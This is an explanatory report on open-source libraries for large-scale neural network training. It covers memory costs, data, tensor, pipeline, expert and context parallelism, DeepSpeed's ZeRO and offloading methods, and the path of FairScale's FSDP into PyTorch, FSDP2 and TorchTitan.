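# Open-source libraries for large-scale AI training and the companies that maintain them

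## What does a large-scale training library do?

A large-scale training library is software that spreads the training of one neural network over many chips. A neural network consists mainly of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time until the network predicts its data well. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and learn from trillions of words, which is far too much for one chip. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million hours of work by GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). A single GPU would have needed about 3,500 years, while the 16,000 that Meta used could do it in roughly 80 days.

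Training one model on thousands of chips is a programming problem of its own, and much of the public knowledge about how to solve it is in a handful of free, open-source libraries. Microsoft started DeepSpeed, and NVIDIA develops Megatron-LM. Meta wrote FairScale, whose central part later moved into PyTorch, the general framework on which all these libraries run. GPT-NeoX comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Colossal-AI from the company HPC-AI Tech. The libraries use different methods, but they all assign the numbers used in training to chips, move them when another chip needs them, and do as much of the moving as possible while the chips are busy with useful arithmetic.

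### One training step and what it stores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model runs a batch of tokens through its layers, from first to last, and produces predictions. The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first and computes each parameter's gradient, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Then the optimizer uses the gradients to update the parameters. Batches are large. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained a model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or about 230,000 steps. A chip can seldom process its whole share of a batch at once, so it works through smaller micro-batches and adds up their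 gradients before the update.

The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to set the size of each change. The parameters, gradients and optimizer values together make up the model states. *ZeRO* (2019), a Microsoft paper by Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, calculates their size assuming mixed-precision training, in which the chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers for speed, while the optimizer works in 32 bits. A 16-bit number holds only two or three significant digits, so many small updates would be lost to rounding without a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

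| Stored for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter, as the two passes use it | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient | 16-bit | 2 |
| Precise copy of the parameter | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 70 billion × 16 bytes, or 1.12 terabytes, of memory for its model states alone. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of memory for its current Rubin GPU, so four of them could hold the model states with 32 gigabytes left for everything else. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model states would completely fill fourteen of them.

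Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and real systems may use more or less. Hugging Face's Nanotron library keeps an extra 32-bit gradient for stability, which raises the total to 20 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes for the same model. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) assumes 32-bit gradients only, for a total of 18 bytes, and describes how to reduce that to 14 by storing the two running averages in 16 bits each.

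The other large item is activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Their size grows in proportion to the batch and, with the plain form of attention (the operation by which a model relates each token to the others), with the square of the sequence length. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave the example of GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The 16-bit parameters took 3 gigabytes and the model states 24, but the activations for 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens took 60. A training library can discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. For GPT-2 this cut the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but required 33% more computation. Newer versions of the technique recompute only results that take up a lot of memory but need little computation, and NVIDIA puts their overhead below 5%.

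### Dividing the work

When a model runs on several chips, the chips have to exchange numbers. They do so mostly through collective operations, which are communication steps that every chip in a group takes part in. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* defines the four that matter most here. Suppose chip A holds the numbers (1, 2) and chip B holds (3, 4).

- All-reduce combines the values from all chips, usually by adding them, and gives everyone the full result. Both chips end with (4, 6).
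- Reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each chip with only its own part, so A gets 4 and B gets 6.
- All-gather collects the parts and gives every chip the whole set. After the reduce-scatter it would give both chips (4, 6), so the two operations in a row equal one all-reduce.
- All-to-all sends a different piece from every chip to every other. A ends with (1, 3) and B with (2, 4).

Every chip in the group must make the same call with the same amount and type of data. If one does not, the program may hang, crash or silently corrupt its numbers, which is one reason to use a library that many people have tested.

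There are five common ways to divide the training itself. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips runs the same model on different data, and an all-reduce averages the gradients so that all copies make the same update. Plain data parallelism saves no memory on model states because every copy is complete. Sharding, as in DeepSpeed's ZeRO method, removes this duplication by storing only part of the model states on each chip.

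Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips. Each chip multiplies with its own piece, and the chips then combine their partial results, typically with two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each all-reduce must finish before the next calculation can begin.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, and each chip passes its activations to the next. Splitting each batch into micro-batches lets later chips work on one while earlier chips process the next. Some chips are still idle at the start and end of each batch. In a simple schedule with p stages and m micro-batches, this idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the working time, or 22% for 8 stages and 32 micro-batches.

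Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses a few of many sub-networks called experts. Different chips hold different experts. One all-to-all sends each token to the chips that hold its experts, and a second returns the results. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

Context parallelism splits a long sequence across chips. Most operations process each token separately and need no communication between chips, but attention combines information from different tokens, so the chips must exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA recommends context parallelism for sequences of about 8,000 tokens or more and advises against it below 4,000, where the overhead usually outweighs the gain.

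Large runs combine several of these kinds of parallelism, and the number of chips they need is the product of the degrees. For example, a run with four-way tensor, two-way context, four-way pipeline and eight-way data parallelism uses 4 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 256 chips.

### Fast links and slow links

The best combination depends heavily on the wiring. Chips inside one server sit close together, so the manufacturer can join them directly with many short, fast connections. Data for another server has to go through a network card, cables and switches, and giving every chip the same speed over that distance would cost far more. A Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes per second over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between chips, but only 0.45 over the network.

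NVLink usually joins eight H100s in a server, but in the more recent GB200 and Rubin racks it joins all 72 GPUs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports how much longer communication takes when a group of chips is too large for NVLink to join. On H100s, sending tokens to their experts with a standard all-to-all took 1.3 milliseconds among 8 chips and 5.8 among 16, because the larger group no longer fitted in one server. On GB200s, where both groups fitted inside the rack, the time barely changed, from 0.735 to 0.743 milliseconds.

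Tensor parallelism slows down in the same way, because the chips communicate several times in every layer and have to wait. Hugging Face found that going from one eight-GPU server to two typically reduced its performance by around 43%, compared with 14% for pipeline parallelism. Pipeline parallelism sends only moderate amounts of data at a few points in the model. Data parallelism can also use slower links, because the chips can average the gradients of the last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones, though Hugging Face found that this overlap began to fail at around 512 GPUs.

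The usual rule, which NVIDIA also gives, is to keep tensor and expert parallelism among chips connected by fast links and to use pipeline parallelism between servers. The remaining chips are used for data parallelism. NVIDIA advises using as much data parallelism as memory allows, because every further division of the model adds communication. On older hardware, the largest mixture-of-experts models may break the rule about fast links, and the library then has to overlap the slow communication with other work.

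### Measuring efficiency

Engineers usually judge the outcome by model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for computation the model itself requires. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ peak FLOPs per second

The number of FLOPs per token is roughly six times the number of parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the factor of six to one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, plus about twice as much computation in the backward pass. Attention adds a further term that grows with sequence length. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token uses count. NVIDIA reports 320 trillion FLOPs per second on each H100 when Megatron trains Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, in 16-bit arithmetic.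 The chip's peak in that format is 989.4 trillion, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), so the MFU is about 32%.

MFU figures from different reports are hard to compare. By definition, MFU excludes recomputed activations, but some reports count them. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs in which counting them raised the figure from 26% to 33%. The figure also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Chips do 4-bit arithmetic much faster than 16-bit, so 4-bit training measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out.

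*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming above 40% and lists 46% for Google's PaLM, a 2022 model trained on 6,144 chips. Some recent runs are well below that. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% for its main phase on up to 512 GPUs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The difference does not necessarily reflect worse engineering, because PaLM used all its parameters for every token, while Beam uses only some of them and so does less arithmetic relative to its communication.

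### The layers of software

A training library sits in the middle of a software stack. The chip makers' own libraries are at the bottom and contain fast routines for arithmetic and communication on their hardware. For collective operations, NVIDIA has NCCL and AMD has RCCL. Both use one set of connections inside a server and another between servers.

A general framework, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX, sits above them. A researcher describes the model in a few hundred lines of Python, and the framework computes the gradients automatically. It also provides the collective operations as ordinary functions, so a skilled team could in principle write everything else itself.

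A training library divides the model among chips, schedules the communication between them and manages memory. It also saves copies of the run, called checkpoints, so that training can resume after a chip fails, and it helps engineers find out why a job has stopped. Users may add a wrapper on top, such as Hugging Face's Accelerate or PyTorch Lightning, which lets them switch on DeepSpeed or PyTorch's own sharding through a few settings.

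The boundaries between these layers change. PyTorch now includes functions that once needed a separate library, and TorchTitan, the Meta project that Liang and colleagues describe, is a training library built almost entirely from PyTorch's own parts. They argued that existing tools were scattered over many repositories, hard to combine and a burden to maintain. They had an interest in criticizing those tools because they were offering a replacement, but anyone who wants tensor parallelism from one project and sharding from another does have to make their data layouts compatible.

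### Licences, maintainers and forks

The training libraries and the frameworks beneath them are open source, though some of NVIDIA's low-level arithmetic libraries are not. An open-source licence is a standing permission from the copyright holder to run, study, change and share the code, commercially or not. The permissive licences common in AI, such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0, require little more than keeping the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents. A company can publish later versions on stricter terms, but in practice it cannot take back what it has already released.

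The maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to accept into the original project. The licence does not entitle anyone to have a change accepted. Maintainers also fix bugs and prepare new versions. If they all work for one company, that company in effect decides what enters the project.

Someone who disagrees with the maintainers, or cannot wait for them, may make a fork, a copy of the code that develops separately. A fork takes little work to start but more to maintain, because someone has to carry over fixes and support for new chips from the original, and this gets harder as the two versions diverge. Many developers therefore try to move their changes back into the main project, which is called upstreaming and again requires the maintainers' consent.

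## How does DeepSpeed fit a large model into limited memory?

Microsoft released DeepSpeed in 2020 and built it around ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer. Despite its name, ZeRO works with an existing optimizer such as Adam, changing which chip stores the optimizer's numbers, the gradients and the parameters.

In ordinary data parallelism, 64 chips hold 64 identical copies of the model states, each taking 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that a chip uses little of this at any moment. It needs a layer's parameters only while it computes that layer, and the optimizer values only at the end of the step. ZeRO therefore makes each chip responsible for one share of the model states, and the chips send each other the rest when they need it.

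### The three stages of ZeRO

Stage 1 shards the optimizer values, which account for 12 of the 16 bytes. With N chips, each chip stores 1/N of these values and updates the matching 1/N of the parameters. An all-gather then brings every chip's copy of the parameters up to date.

Stage 2 shards the gradients as well. Each chip updates only some of the parameters, so it needs the averaged gradients for only those parameters. As the backward pass produces each gradient, the chips average their versions of it, store the result on the chip that needs it, and delete the gradient from the others.

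Stage 3 also shards the parameters, as does FSDP, PyTorch's own version of the method. Just before a layer runs, the chips collect its parameters from one another, and afterwards each chip deletes those outside its share. This happens twice in every training step because the backward pass needs the parameters again.

Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated how much memory a model with 7.5 billion parameters needs on 64 chips. In the formulas, Ψ is the number of parameters and N is the number of chips.

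| Method | Model states per chip, in bytes | 7.5 billion parameters, 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 16Ψ | 120 GB |
| Stage 1 | 4Ψ + 12Ψ/N | 31.4 GB |
| Stage 2 | 2Ψ + 14Ψ/N | 16.6 GB |
| Stage 3 | 16Ψ/N | 1.9 GB |

In stage 1, each chip holds all 4 × 7.5 = 30 gigabytes of parameters and gradients, plus a 64th of the 90 gigabytes of optimizer values, or 1.4 gigabytes. In stage 2, each chip holds all 15 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters, plus a 64th of the other 105 gigabytes. Stage 3 divides all 120 gigabytes evenly among the 64 chips.

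In the first two stages, adding chips cannot reduce the memory needed on each chip below a certain minimum. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stage 2 needs at least 140 gigabytes per chip, which is too much for an 80-gigabyte H100. Stage 3 needs 17.5 gigabytes per chip for the same model on 64 chips. By this arithmetic, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 of the V100 GPUs of the time, at about 16 gigabytes each. Rajbhandari and colleagues added that training it on that hardware could take more than a year, and the system they tested had only the first two stages.

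Stages 1 and 2 need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, whose all-reduce moves about 2Ψ numbers per chip, Ψ in a reduce-scatter and Ψ in an all-gather. They use the same two operations but update the parameters between them. The reduce-scatter delivers the averaged gradients, each chip updates its share of the parameters, and the all-gather distributes the new parameters.

Stage 3 needs an all-gather of the parameters for the forward pass, another for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients. This raises total communication from 2Ψ to 3Ψ, a 50% increase. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per number, each chip moves 45 gigabytes per step instead of 30. Larger batches make this communication easier to overlap with computation, because the chips do more arithmetic for the same amount of data moved.

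In tests on 400 V100s, ZeRO's first two stages, combined with tensor parallelism inside each server, trained a 100-billion-parameter model at 38 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, more than ten times the speed of Megatron-LM alone. The comparison favored ZeRO because Megatron-LM alone had to run tensor parallelism across servers, where the links are too slow for it. A more lasting result was that doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed between 64 and 400 GPUs. With more GPUs, each one stores a smaller share of the model states and can use the free memory for a larger batch.

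ZeRO also reduces the memory used by activations and lost to fragmentation. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in a group normally stores the same activations, but ZeRO can shard them across the group. For a 100-billion-parameter model on groups of 16 GPUs, this cut activation memory from about 33 gigabytes per GPU to 2. Fragmentation occurs because training constantly allocates and frees blocks of memory of different sizes, which leaves gaps too small to use. Some runs failed for lack of memory with over 30% of it still free, so DeepSpeed reserves continuous blocks in advance for the data that has to stay in memory longest.

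### Using the processor's memory and the disks

Sharding helps only those who have many GPUs. Offloading moves model states to the memory of the server's ordinary processor (CPU), which is usually larger than that of its GPUs, or to its disks, which hold far more still. But the CPU computes much more slowly than a GPU, and the link between them has limited bandwidth.

*ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) splits training between the GPU and the CPU according to how much computation each part needs. Computation in the forward and backward passes grows with the number of parameters times the batch size, so both passes stay on the GPU. The optimizer's work grows only with the number of parameters, so the optimizer step moves to the CPU, along with the optimizer state and the gradients. This leaves 2 of the 16 bytes per parameter on the GPU. In each step, the GPU sends 16-bit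 gradients to the CPU and receives 16-bit parameters, a total of 4 bytes per parameter. The paper shows that no other split could save as much GPU memory without more traffic or more work for the CPU.

On one V100 with 32 gigabytes, this raised the largest trainable model from 1.4 billion parameters to 13 billion. How much it slows training depends on the batch size. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the optimizer step took 2.57 seconds on the CPU and 1 second on the GPU, even with the team's version of Adam, which was more than five times as fast as PyTorch's CPU version. With a large batch, the GPU's own work takes so long that the difference hardly matters. For small batches, DeepSpeed can let the GPU start the next step with parameters that are one update old. This made training 12% to 59% faster, and although it alters the calculation slightly, the test models were just as accurate.

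With enough GPUs, offloading makes training slower. When Ren and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 to 128 GPUs, stage 2 without offloading ran out of memory on 16 or fewer. On 32 GPUs, offloading was slightly faster because it left room for larger batches. On 64 and 128, stage 2 alone also had enough memory for larger batches, and it was faster because it did not have to exchange data with the CPU.

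Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) combined offloading with stage 3 in *ZeRO-Infinity* and extended offloading to disk. Each of their servers had 16 V100s with half a terabyte of GPU memory in total, 1.5 terabytes of processor memory and 28 terabytes of disk. They counted 20 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needed about 20 terabytes and fitted on one server's disks.

A single GPU could read only about 12 gigabytes per second from processor memory or disk, too slow for efficient training, which needed about 70 for parameters and gradients. Earlier versions of ZeRO assigned each parameter to one GPU, which would have had to fetch it alone and send it to the others while their connections sat idle. ZeRO-Infinity splits every parameter among all the GPUs, which fetch their pieces at the same time and then combine them over the fast links between GPUs. On one server, this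 raised the rate to about 48 gigabytes per second from processor memory and 25 from disk, and each additional server raises it further. While one layer runs, the software also assembles the next layer on the GPUs, transfers the one after that from processor memory, and reads the following one from disk.

On 512 GPUs, the largest model ZeRO-Infinity could train had 32 trillion parameters, about 50 times as many as a combination of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism could hold. At 500 billion parameters, where both approaches worked, they were about equally fast. Beyond that, ZeRO-Infinity slowed from a peak of 49 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU to 43 at 10 trillion parameters and 34 at 20 trillion. It slowed because stored activations filled the CPU memory and limited the batch to little more than one sequence per GPU, not because of the disks.

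A model that fits into memory may still take too long to train from scratch. With models of up to 100 billion parameters, one 16-GPU server ran at just over 40 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU. At six FLOPs per parameter for each token, the largest of these models would train on about 1,100 tokens per second, so a trillion tokens would take 30 years. The practical use of a single server is fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with comparatively little data.

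### SuperOffload

ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity are both designed for a slow link between the GPU and the processor. NVIDIA has since put a GPU and a processor into one package, which it calls a superchip. In one superchip, the GH200, the two exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 32 in the servers used to test ZeRO-Offload. *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) found that ZeRO-Offload still left the GPU of a GH200 idle for 40% to 50% of each step.

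Much of this was waiting. Before an update, the processor has to check the gradients for invalid numbers and measure their overall size, so that it can scale them down ("clip" them) if they are too large. It cannot do either until the last gradient has arrived, and meanwhile the GPU has no new parameters to work with. With SuperOffload, which is now part of DeepSpeed, the processor starts updating parameters as each group of gradients arrives and runs the checks during the GPU's next forward pass. If a check fails, the software undoes the update and either repeats it with clipped gradients or skips the step, so the outcome is the same as in ordinary training.

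This works because the checks seldom fail. In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 superchips, the software often had to undo updates during the first 1,000 steps, but it did so only 93 times in the next 79,000, taking about two seconds each time.

Lian and colleagues made several other changes. The last gradients to leave the backward pass belong to the first layers, which the GPU needs first in the next step, so SuperOffload updates those layers on the GPU. It also converts gradients from 16 to 32 bits before sending them. This doubles the traffic, but on the fast link it took only about half as long as converting them on the processor. For a model with 5 billion parameters, they switched on the improvements one after another:

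| Added in turn | Trillion FLOPs per second |
|---|---|
| None (similar to ZeRO-Offload) | 116 |
| Adam rewritten for the superchip's processor | 128 |
| Number conversion on the GPU | 144 |
| Updating first, checking later | 209 |
| Last updates on the GPU | 239 |

The main comparison used one GH200 with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory and 480 gigabytes of CPU memory, a batch size of 8, and GPT-like models of many sizes. When a method ran out of memory, the team tried both smaller micro-batches and recomputation and reported the faster result. SuperOffload was on average twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload, and it could train models of up to 25 billion parameters, compared with 15 billion for ZeRO-Offload and 3.5 billion for plain PyTorch. It was up to 67% faster than plain PyTorch even on models that fit on the GPU without offloading, because it moved the optimizer step off the GPU and freed enough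 memory to avoid recomputing activations.

On 4 and 16 superchips, SuperOffload also beat stage 3 without offloading, by up to 37%. The tests stopped at 16 superchips, and plain sharding overtook ZeRO-Offload only at 64 GPUs, so the tests do not show whether SuperOffload would still be faster on a large cluster. Even the best figure in the table is about 24% of the GPU's peak.

### Ulysses and long sequences

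With very long sequences, activations take up more memory than model states. Lian and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model has 112 gigabytes of model states but needs 2 terabytes for the activations of a million-token sequence. DeepSpeed handles such sequences with Ulysses, a form of context parallelism that its developers call sequence parallelism.

Ulysses relies on the model computing attention in many separate "heads", each of which relates the tokens to one another in its own way. For example, four chips might share a sequence of 80,000 tokens in a model with 32 heads.

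1. Each chip takes 20,000 tokens and computes the inputs to attention for them, which are three sets of numbers called queries, keys and values. It does so for all 32 heads.
2. In an all-to-all, the chips exchange these numbers. Each chip now has the queries, keys and values of all 80,000 tokens, but only for 8 heads.
3. Each chip computes attention for its 8 heads over the whole sequence. It can use any attention routine written for a single chip.
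4. A second all-to-all returns the results, so that each chip again has its own 20,000 tokens with all the heads and can finish the layer alone.

For N tokens, P chips and h numbers per token, the first exchange moves 3Nh/P numbers over each link and the second moves Nh/P, for a total of 4Nh/P per layer. If the sequence length and the number of chips both double, the traffic per link stays the same. *DeepSpeed Ulysses* (Jacobs, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) reports that the sequence parallelism then used in Megatron-LM moved 4Nh numbers over each link per layer, regardless of the number of chips.

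Jacobs and colleagues compared the two methods on 32 and 64 A100 GPUs, with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. Ulysses was up to 2.5 times as fast and could handle sequences four times as long. Some of that lead came from combining Ulysses with ZeRO stage 3, which left room for larger batches. The comparison is also dated, because NVIDIA now recommends a different form of context parallelism. In a separate test with sequences of 131,072 tokens, going from 64 to 256 GPUs made each step 3.3 times as fast instead of four times, so communication slowed training somewhat.

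Ulysses cannot use more chips than the model has attention heads. Debian's copy of the Hugging Face Accelerate guide also mentions this limit. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends Ulysses for chips with fast links between them.

Combining Ulysses with offloading allows training on much longer sequences. Snowflake's *Arctic Long Sequence Training (ALST)* also describes moving stored activations to processor memory and processing parts of each layer in small pieces. With these techniques, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can train on sequences of 500,000 tokens on one H100, 3.7 million on one server and 15 million on four servers, according to DeepSpeed's *Arctic Long Sequence Training (ALST) for HF Transformers integration*. Lian and colleagues combined Ulysses with SuperOffload to train a 13-billion-parameter model on million-token sequences with eight superchips, at an MFU of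 55%. Long sequences make a high MFU easier to reach because the arithmetic in attention grows faster than the communication.

### What DeepSpeed offers in 2026

ZeRO became popular partly because it requires changing only a few lines of a training program, whereas tensor and expert parallelism used to require rewriting the model. DeepSpeed now automates much of that rewriting. Its AutoTP feature splits the layers of models from Hugging Face's Transformers library among chips. AutoTP can also follow the splitting plans that come with those models, according to the release notes *pypi deepspeed 0.18.9*.

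AutoEP does the same for mixture-of-experts models. According to DeepSpeed's *AutoEP (Automatic Expert Parallelism)*, the software finds a model's expert layers at start-up by their names and shapes, then replaces them with versions that send tokens to experts on other chips. It has ready-made patterns for six model families, including Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M3. For a Qwen3.5 model on 16 H100s, one fine-tuning step took about 325 milliseconds, or 266 with DeepEP, a faster communication library from DeepSeek. AutoEP does not support some combinations, such as ZeRO stage 3 with sequence parallelism.

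Compilers are another way to automate the work. Normally DeepSpeed collects parameters layer by layer as the model runs. A compiler can analyse the whole sequence of operations beforehand and plan the communication. In their 2026 tutorial *Building Efficient Large-Scale Model Systems with DeepSpeed*, Ruwase, Zhang and colleagues present DeepCompile, which schedules communication this way. A related tool, AutoSP, uses PyTorch's compiler to add sequence parallelism automatically.

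DeepSpeed can also store the model states in fewer bits. PyTorch's *Enhancing Multimodal Training and Memory Efficiency with DeepSpeed* reports that this lowers peak memory by up to 40% without harming training.

Many people can use these features without writing any DeepSpeed code. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) named the lack of support in Hugging Face's tools as an obstacle to using Ulysses. Developers have since built Ulysses into Accelerate, the Transformers Trainer and TRL, a library for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Hugging Face's *Ulysses Sequence Parallelism* describes. In the Trainer, the user selects DeepSpeed as the backend and sets the number of chips per sequence, and the Trainer divides the data. Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* gives an example with one sequence of a million tokens per step on a single eight-GPU server.

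It is harder to establish which large models people train with DeepSpeed today. DeepSpeed's own list names ten models, including Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion), and most date from 2020 to 2022. The list relies on user submissions, so other models trained with DeepSpeed may be missing from it. Ruwase and colleagues call DeepSpeed one of the most widely adopted open-source frameworks for large-model training in research and industry, but they work on the project and name no recent model that used it.

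DeepSpeed is active, with six releases in the first quarter of 2026 according to *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* by the PyTorch Foundation, which now hosts the project. Much of the recent work concerns training that comes after a model's first, most expensive round. AutoEP's developers measure fine-tuning steps, TRL is a library for adapting finished models, and the 2026 tutorial covers reinforcement learning. DeepSpeed's clearest role today is therefore in adapting existing models, often on one or a few servers, and there is little public evidence of its use in recent frontier-scale training.

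## How did FairScale's work become part of PyTorch?

Engineers in the AI research group at Facebook, now Meta, started FairScale in July 2020. It extended PyTorch with a collection of tools that researchers could use separately or together. According to the copy of FairScale's README on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the developers forked their tensor parallelism from Megatron-LM and their pipeline parallelism from torchgpipe, a library by the Korean company Kakao Brain. They wrote other tools themselves, including one that sharded the optimizer values, much like stage 1 of ZeRO.

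In early 2021 FairScale's developers released Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), an implementation of ZeRO's third stage, which shards all the model states. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that Microsoft had already popularized the method and presented FSDP as an easy way to use it. In the simplest case, a user replaced the call to PyTorch's ordinary data parallelism with one to FSDP, and training gave identical results with less memory. The announcement also noted that users had to decide how to group the layers to save the most memory, that they had to make sure all GPUs started from the same parameters, and that only some optimizers worked.

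### One training step with FSDP

FSDP divides a model into units, typically one per layer, and each chip stores an equal share of every unit. *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a training step that follows stage 3 of ZeRO. In the forward pass, the chips all-gather each unit's parameters, run the unit and delete the parameters they received from other chips. In the backward pass they do the same in reverse order, and after each unit a reduce-scatter leaves every chip with the averaged gradients for its own share. Each chip then updates its share and doesn't need to send the new values to the others, because the next forward pass will gather them.

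Because the chips assemble only one unit at a time, each needs room for its share of the whole model plus the complete parameters of the largest unit. If a model has 70 billion parameters in 80 equal layers and is split across 64 chips, each chip holds 1.1 billion parameters plus 0.9 billion, or about 2 billion instead of 70 billion. Smaller units save more memory but break the communication into smaller pieces, which is inefficient. When Zhao and colleagues sent about a billion numbers in ever smaller pieces, the total time rose sharply once each all-gather carried fewer than 33 million.

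To keep the chips busy, FSDP gathers the next unit's parameters while the current unit is still running. In the backward pass, the chips cannot send gradients and parameters at the same time, so FSDP sends the next parameters first because the computation cannot continue without them. PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time, with no advance record of the full sequence, so FSDP records the order of the units in each forward pass and reverses it for the backward pass.

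FSDP can also shard the model only within a group of GPUs, such as one server, and keep a complete copy in each group, which Zhao and colleagues call hybrid sharding. With M parameters and G GPUs per server, each GPU then exchanges about 2M/G numbers per step with other servers, compared with about 3M if the whole cluster shares one copy. For eight-GPU servers, this cuts traffic between servers to about a twelfth, but each server needs enough memory for all the model states.

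### The move into PyTorch

PyTorch 1.11, released in 2022, included FSDP as a prototype. The PyTorch developers said they had chosen the main features from FairScale, reworked them, redesigned the interface and improved performance. FairScale was to remain the place for research, and features that proved widely useful would be added to PyTorch one by one.

Zhao and colleagues gave a technical reason for the move: add-ons often rely on internal parts of the framework that change quickly, and those changes can break them. FairScale had already run into this problem when a bug in PyTorch's core interfered with an experimental option to keep parameters on disk. According to the changelog on GitHub, the option then worked only with PyTorch 1.12, which did not yet have a stable release. FairScale's developers later removed the option to simplify the code.

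Once FSDP was part of PyTorch, its developers could also change the framework itself. For example, PyTorch used to create the whole model on one device before training, which is impossible if the model is too large for any single device. Zhao and colleagues added a way to create the model on a "fake" device that uses no GPU memory and only records the steps for setting the initial parameters. FSDP then repeats those steps on the real GPUs, one unit at a time, and shards each unit before starting the next.

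PyTorch's developers tested the new version on 128 A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each. A 175-billion-parameter model ran at 159 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, 51% of the peak, and a trillion-parameter model ran at 84 trillion, or 27%. The larger model was slower mainly because it nearly filled the GPUs' memory, so much of the time went to memory management. These speed tests used random data and the optimizer SGD, which is simpler than Adam and needs much less memory because, in its basic form, it stores no running averages.

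### What FSDP2 changed

The first version of FSDP joined all the parameters in a unit into one long array. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a small layer of 12 weights and 3 other parameters. FSDP puts the 15 numbers in a row, adds an unused number to make 16, and gives one to each of 16 GPUs. This suits NVIDIA's communication library, which is fastest when every GPU sends the same amount of data in one large block.

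The drawback is that a chip's share may begin in the middle of one matrix and end in the middle of another. As Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation* explains, a single array also has no natural place for the properties of each parameter, such as its number format or whether training should change it. This matters for fine-tuning, which often trains only a few parameters and freezes the rest. Facebook had warned in 2021 that parameters joined this way could not have different optimizer settings.

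The rewritten version, FSDP2, shards each parameter separately. By default it splits a matrix by rows, so each of 8 chips stores 512 complete rows of a 4,096-row matrix. It represents the matrix as a DTensor, or distributed tensor, a PyTorch object that holds a chip's local piece along with a description of the whole matrix and how it is split across chips. FSDP2 still collects all of a unit's parameters in one all-gather, because many small all-gathers would be slow.

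This makes it easier to add other kinds of parallelism. Suppose two servers have four GPUs each. Tensor parallelism can divide a matrix among the four GPUs in each server, and FSDP2 can then divide each of those pieces between the two servers. The DTensor describes both divisions on a two-by-four grid of GPUs, and each method communicates along its own dimension of the grid. With the old array, the software had to separately track which numbers belonged to which matrix before it could divide them another way.

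Saving a model became simpler too. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024) states that each chip can now save its share without communicating, whereas the first version needed an all-gather, in which the chips collect each other's shares. Frozen and trainable parameters can now be in the same unit, and the chips can convert parameters to 8 bits before sending them, which halves the traffic compared with 16 bits. The direct gains in efficiency were small. Liang and colleagues found that, for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the new version used 7% less memory per GPU and ran 1.5% faster than the first.

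### TorchTitan

FSDP2 handles only data parallelism. TorchTitan is a complete training system that combines it with PyTorch's tensor, pipeline and context parallelism, a combination Liang and colleagues call 4D parallelism. It keeps the model definition, the code that divides the model among GPUs, and the training loop separate. To set up a run, TorchTitan first creates the model without allocating memory for its parameters and cuts it into pipeline stages. Within each stage, it splits each matrix as specified in a tensor parallelism plan, then applies FSDP2 to each layer. Each GPU then allocates memory for its own parameters and initializes them. For context parallelism, TorchTitan replaces the model's calls to the attention function with a version that works across GPUs.

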